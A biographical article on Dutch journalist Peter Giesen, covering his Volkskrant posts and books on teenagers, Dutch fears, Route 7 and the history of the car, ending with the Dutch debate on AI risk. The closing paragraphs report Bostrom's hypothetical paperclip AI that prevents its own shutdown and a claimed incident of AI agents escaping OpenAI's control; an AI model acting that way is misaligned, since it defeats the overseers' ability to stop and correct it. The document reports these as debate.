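# Peter Giesen, journalist and essayist at de Volkskrant

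## History graduate, newspaper editor and historian of fear, 1991 to about 2012

Peter Giesen (born 1959) is a Dutch journalist and essayist who has worked for the daily de Volkskrant since 1991. He studied history, and his publisher, Uitgeverij Cossee, lists his interests as history, sociology and philosophy on its author page, *Peter Giesen*. Before becoming the paper's Paris correspondent, he held several editorial posts and wrote two books, one about teenagers and one about the fears of the Dutch.

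De Volkskrant, whose name means "the people's paper", is a centre-left daily based in Amsterdam. It is the third-largest newspaper in the Netherlands, with 322,934 active subscriptions in 2025, and is popular among voters of the left-wing party Progressief Nederland. It first appeared in 1919 and became a morning daily in 1921. It was originally part of the Roman Catholic "pillar", one of the religious and political blocs that ran their own parties, schools and newspapers in the Netherlands for much of the twentieth century. The paper stopped publishing in 1941, during the German occupation, and returned in May 1945, when its office moved from Den Bosch to Amsterdam. It turned left in the 1960s and began moving back towards the centre in 1980, about a decade before Giesen arrived.

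Giesen was education editor, head of the op-ed section, and science editor and commentator. Uitgeverij Cossee lists the posts in that order but gives no dates. The op-ed section carries signed opinion articles, many by outside contributors, so its head mainly chooses and edits other people's arguments. A commentator writes the newspaper's own editorials.

### Two books

Giesen's first book was *Laat me feesten: het eeuwige misverstand over jongeren* ("Let me party: the eternal misunderstanding about young people"), a 127-page work published by Podium in Amsterdam. Uitgeverij Cossee describes its subject as the "supposed and true problems of teenagers". Harvard Library's catalogue gives a copyright date of 1999. Cossee dates the book to 1991, probably by mistake, perhaps because Giesen joined de Volkskrant that year. Harvard files it under the social conditions of youth, conflict between generations,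 and social values.

*Land van lafaards?* ("Land of cowards?") followed in 2007, published by Inmerc in Wormer. It is a much larger work, at 335 pages with a bibliography and an index. It surveys and analyses what Dutch people have feared, mainly in the twentieth century, including violence, the outside world and foreigners. Uitgeverij Cossee describes it as a book about the history of fear in the Netherlands but does not give Giesen's answer to the question in the title.

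## France and the car: the Paris correspondence and two later books

After *Land van lafaards?*, Giesen moved to France as de Volkskrant's chief correspondent in Paris. Uitgeverij Cossee describes the appointment as recent in an undated note, so the year he started is uncertain. He was apparently still based there in the autumn of 2017, when he drove to Peugeot-Citroën's design centre in Vélizy-Villacoublay, between Paris and Versailles, to interview Peugeot's chief designer (Giesen, 2023). Two of his books draw on France and its roads: *Retour de France*, about a journey through the country, and *Autopia*, a history of the car that opens with that interview.

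### Retour de France

In Dutch a *retour* is a return ticket, and the title is also a pun on the Tour de France. The road in the book is Route 7, the old road from Paris to the Côte d'Azur. France has been the favourite holiday country of the Dutch for decades, but they now speed through it on the motorway, whereas Route 7 wound through towns and villages. Dokumente/Documents (2015), a Franco-German magazine, calls it the longest and most beautiful of the fourteen numbered national roads that start from Point Zéro, the marker in front of Notre-Dame. It runs for about a thousand kilometres to the Italian border, and the singer Charles Trenet wrote a popular song about driving or hitchhiking along it to the southern beaches. The magazine was reporting on two German authors who had known the road since childhood and had driven it again to find out what had changed.

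Giesen uses the road in a similar way. His subtitle describes a nostalgic route to the France of today, and he uses each stop to introduce a subject. The description of *Retour de France* on BookBeat, an audiobook and e-book service, lists Islam in the *banlieues* (the suburbs of the big cities), court culture at Versailles and the importance of Catholicism in Nevers, along with art, the car industry, farming and food. Versailles is a detour to the west, but Nevers is on the old road. It is an obvious place to write about Catholicism because the body of Bernadette Soubirous, the visionary of Lourdes, lies in a former convent there.

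The idea linking these stops is that France repeatedly tries to join the modern age, and each time returns to its colourful past to refresh itself. Ariejan Korteweg, another Volkskrant correspondent in Paris, covered some of the same ground, including the banlieues and the Peugeot workshops, in *Surplace*, named after the cycling term for balancing on a stationary bicycle. Unlike Giesen, Korteweg sees a country standing still. According to BookBeat, he considers today's France to be the France of the past, a beautiful still life, and asks whether standing still might even be an advantage.

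That claim is more interesting than Korteweg's but harder to test, because almost anything can be made to fit it. A new factory counts as an attempt to be modern, and a village market as a return to the past. Lasting modernisation would count against it, and France has achieved that in some fields. The country has run high-speed trains since 1981 and gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and it has not abandoned either. The thesis probably describes how the French talk about their country better than what they have built.

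Giesen's visit to Peugeot is a small test of this idea. The designer, Gilles Vidal, had just finished new versions of the 3008 and 5008, which were selling very well. He had fitted larger wheels and put a slight bend in the line running from the rear lights to the bonnet, and Giesen thought this gave the small SUV a certain French elegance. A modern product with some of the old style fits the idea. But Vidal told Giesen that the car had reached a tipping point, with electric cars, self-driving cars and 3D-printed production all on the way, and that he found it an interesting time to be a designer. Giesen, however, felt mainly a sense of loss as he drove back to Paris.

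In this scene, at least, the Dutch visitor is the one who feels nostalgic. The same may be true of Route 7 itself, which Dutch readers remember from holidays, while the people who live along it also use it to get to work.

### Autopia

Alfabet Uitgevers published Giesen's *Autopia: Hoe de auto onze wereld veranderde* ("How the car changed our world") in 2023. He calls it both a cultural history and a requiem. He dedicates it to his parents, from whose Volkswagen Beetle he first saw the wider world. He writes that the Beetle symbolized his family's rise into the middle class, as it did for many other families.

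The ten chapters are roughly chronological. The car begins as a toy for the rich, and BookBeat's *Autopia* page describes the first owners as adventurers who wanted the thrill of speed and a flirtation with death. Henry Ford then makes the first "volkswagen", literally a people's car. A chapter on the search for a European equivalent covers Citroën, Renault, Mussolini and Hitler. The golden age is 1950s America, and ordinary Europeans get cars only after the war. These five chapters fill about two-thirds of the main text. The rest covers the disenchantment with the car, the rise of the Japanese makers, the SUV, the electric car and the car of the future. Giesen writes about industrialists and also about artists who loved the car, including Bertolt Brecht and Elvis Presley.

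Giesen considers the car the most important technology of the twentieth century because of the way of life that grew up around it. In 1900 most people, directors and labourers alike, lived close to their work, and factories and offices stood in the middle of town. The car replaced this mixed city with industrial estates, office parks, commuter towns and shopping centres, many of which are hard to reach without a car. People gained freedom, holidays, access to nature and a house in a green suburb. Family life withdrew into what Giesen calls a cocoon, consisting of one's own home and car. According to BookBeat's summary, only car owners took part in the modern age.

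Giesen writes in the introduction that people with more and less schooling increasingly live apart, each in their own world. He places this directly after the account of the car and the city but does not quite say that the car caused the separation, although the book's publicity does. BookBeat describes the socially mixed city giving way to "bubbles" of higher- and lower-educated people, and Shared Stories, which offers the book to foreign publishers on its *Autopia* page, describes a wider class divide. The car certainly made it easier for people to live far from those unlike them, but it did not give them a reason to do so. Railways and trams were carrying the middle classes out to suburbs before most families had a car, and house prices and the growth of higher education also affect who lives next to whom.

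The publicity also overstates the law. BookBeat says Europe will ban the production of cars in 2035. Shared Stories limits this to cars with combustion engines, but still describes an end to production ordered by the European Union. The EU regulation, adopted in 2023, requires new cars and vans registered in the EU from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust. It does not stop factories from building petrol cars for export, and it does not affect cars already on the road. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the target to a 90 per cent cut in emissions, which would let manufacturers keep selling some new combustion cars in Europe after 2035. Giesen is more cautious than the publicity, writing only that the car as we know it will not be around much longer.

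Shared Stories quotes praise for the book on its promotional page. The Dutch newspaper NRC gave it four stars, liked the anecdotes and called it a lucid description of social change. The historian Philipp Blom read it as a book about human hubris, crisis and opportunity.

### The car without a driver

On the drive back to Paris, Giesen missed the noise, among other things. He writes that an electric motor is about as exciting as a tumble dryer, and that circuit boards and batteries are less romantic than gearwheels and oil. The self-driving car takes away more, because the driver loses the physical contact with the machine that comes from accelerating, changing gear and steering through a bend. The historian of technology Gijs Mom called the car a "men's vibrator", though Giesen adds that some women also experience driving as a bodily adventure. Car lovers and critics of technology fear that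 the adventure machine will become a "Googlemobile", in which passengers stare at screens while Google collects their data and sends them advertisements.

Vidal made the practical case. Commuters often spend more than an hour a day driving, time they could put to better use. Drivers are also the most dangerous element in traffic, while a computer does not drink, get distracted or attempt risky overtaking. Vidal thought that the law might one day forbid people to drive, and that our grandchildren would find it irresponsible that we ever did. The car would become an extension of the house, with comfortable furniture and perhaps house plants. Vidal, who likes paper magazines, also wanted small cupboards for them.

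This leads Giesen to ask why anyone would keep paying for a private car once the romance of driving has gone. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gives one answer in *Homo Deus*. His car is parked for most of the day. An algorithm with data on his habits could send a self-driving car at 8.04 to take him to the university, use it for other people during the day, and send another at 18.11 to bring him home. Harari estimates that fifty million shared cars could replace a billion private ones. Cities would need fewer roads, bridges, tunnels and parking spaces, and could use the land for housing, playgrounds and parks.

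That is one shared car for every twenty private ones, which would be hard to achieve at rush hour. A car taking Harari to work at 8.04 cannot also collect a neighbour who leaves at the same time for the other side of town. The figure only works if commuters share rides or travel at different hours. Giesen expects electric robotaxis to allow a way of life that is less centred on status and consumption, and better for the climate and the city. His own history of the car gives some reason to doubt this. If the car separated home from work by making distance bearable, a car in which people can read, work or sleep could push the two further apart.

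In 2023 Giesen observed that self-driving cars were proving much harder to build than the technology gurus had promised, but he gave this little weight. Around 2000 he had attended a conference on new media where visitors could try a telephone with a primitive internet connection. Most of them scorned it, rightly in his view. Seven years later, as he puts it with some exaggeration, everyone had an iPhone. His caution about dismissing the technology was sensible, because Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling rides in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020.

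Giesen sees the greater obstacle as cultural. Harari treats the car as a rational way of getting from A to B, while *Autopia* is a history of people who wanted it for pleasure, status and power. Giesen cites the American writer Tom Wolfe, who wrote in the 1960s that Ford and Chevrolet, like Louis XIV at Versailles, were giving the dreams of their time a fixed form. Wolfe saw cars as freedom, style, sex, power, motion and colour all at once. A robotaxi sent by an algorithm offers little of that.

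Even so, Giesen does not think the change is impossible, because the car has already lost some of its standing. Most people still find their car important, but it is no longer the sacred cow it was in the 1960s, when owners washed it every week and faithfully put it in the garage. People who want to look modern now show how they run their whole lives from a smartphone, and Giesen thinks Wolfe's list suits the phone even better than the car. Even a robotaxi seems old-fashioned to him next to artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which he calls the key technologies of the twenty-first century.

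The SUV complicates this, because buyers who carry smartphones have gone on paying extra for bigger and showier cars. Giesen gives the SUV its own chapter, subtitled "the return of lust", and SUVs had just brought Vidal his great success.

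## Essays on philosophy and society, and artificial intelligence from 2023

Uitgeverij Cossee's biography of Giesen ends with his Paris appointment. It is unclear when he left Paris, what post he took up next, or whether he still writes for de Volkskrant in 2026. A search found no newspaper essays by him on philosophy, politics or AI, but it did not cover the paper's archive, so he may well have written some.

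Giesen's known remarks on AI come from *Autopia*, where AI is a side issue. He calls it a key technology of this century but otherwise mostly reports other people's views, such as Harari's on shared self-driving cars. He does not discuss machines escaping human control in these passages, a subject Dutch writers and campaigners were debating the year the book came out.

Two of Giesen's colleagues at de Volkskrant later wrote articles close to his interests. In *Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in 'Nexus' over AI*, Laurens Verhagen (2024) reviewed Harari's book on information networks; according to the headline, Harari regularly overreaches. In *De mens is niet te reduceren tot een stukje code*, Tom Grosfeld (2025) wrote about Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a critic of AI.

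### The Dutch debate of 2023

On 13 June 2023, campaigners presented a petition to the Dutch parliament, asking politicians to bring AI under human control before the end of the year. Mark Thiessen of the think tank De Nieuwe Vrije Eeuw and Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament, explained the petition in de Volkskrant that day. Nearly 600 well-known Dutch people had already signed, according to Dommering (2023), an emeritus professor of information law. They included the essayist Bas Heijne and the columnist Sander Schimmelpenninck.

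Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, had written a first draft that gave more space to the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He told Van Heezik (2023), in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, that fewer people would have signed that version. The final text therefore focused mostly on prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Even so, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and the research institute Waag Futurelab refused to sign. The following month, Waag's director, Marleen Stikker, was asked in HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023) whether AI would soon lead a life of its own, and she answered "nonsense".

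In the classic version of that fear, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It would realise that people might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. Meindertsma thought in late 2023 that an AI that could end humanity might exist within a year. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, was more careful, writing that current systems were nowhere near an existential danger but that nobody could be sure about the next one, two or five years.

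Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told Van Heezik that such talk draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. He thinks it suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a future danger than face regulation now. The best evidence for this came from Britain and Brussels. In October 2023, prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted a public statement on the risk of extinction while promising not to rush into regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement, yet Time magazine found that his company had successfully lobbied the European Union to keep ChatGPT out of the "high risk" category of its AI law, where the strictest rules apply.

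The Dutch petition fits Dobbe's argument less well, because the people worried about extinction put existing harms first and asked for political action within months. A warning also isn't false just because a company has an interest in it. Van Heezik traces much of the movement's money to technology billionaires but rejects the idea of a conspiracy, pointing out that they compete with one another. The article overstates their role when it names Elon Musk as a founder of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford, and Musk's money came about ten years later.

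Some of the critics had other worries. Marietje Schaake, a technology-policy expert at Stanford University, told the historian Maarten van Rossem in *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023) that she did not belong to the "alarmist school" but was concerned about democracy. Dommering thought that people raise the alarm at every new form of AI, partly out of a superstition that a robot is about to take humanity's place at the top of nature. He recalled the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the "Chinese Room". In Dommering's version, a computer translates a Chinese text perfectly by following instructions, without knowing any Chinese.

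Searle's argument about understanding does not refute Bostrom's, because the paperclip machine needs a goal and the means to pursue it but does not have to understand anything in Searle's sense. Dommering is more persuasive on the law. He argues that the panic focuses on the output of AI systems, such as discriminatory decisions, when the data and instructions that go in matter at least as much. Copyright and privacy law already apply to that material. He expected the European AI law to solve only a small part of the problem, and wanted courts and regulators to rely on the rules in each field, guided by four common principles. He did see a danger in chatbots, which can spread unverified answers that sound authoritative and can be used for political manipulation.

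The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping spoke on the talk show *Eva* about the chance that AI would exterminate humanity. A group of critics replied in a letter to the Dutch magazine *Vrij Nederland*. They suspected he was relying on an estimate of about 10 per cent by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, and said no one had ever shown a basis for that number. They also objected to his describing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, as "panicking" and acting on their own initiative. They wrote that agents always depend on ordinary software and network connections, which people can control and shut off.

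Klöpping had also talked about an incident in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents and stopped the experiment once it found out. The letter granted that a hack made possible partly by language models was serious. It is right that such a hack does not yield a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and it asked whether the real fault was poor monitoring. But its reassurance depends on someone noticing in time that a connection needs to be shut off. A month later the magazine HP/De Tijd, in *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026), asked two other Dutch technology experts, Felienne Hermans and Bert Hubert, whether AI could end humanity.
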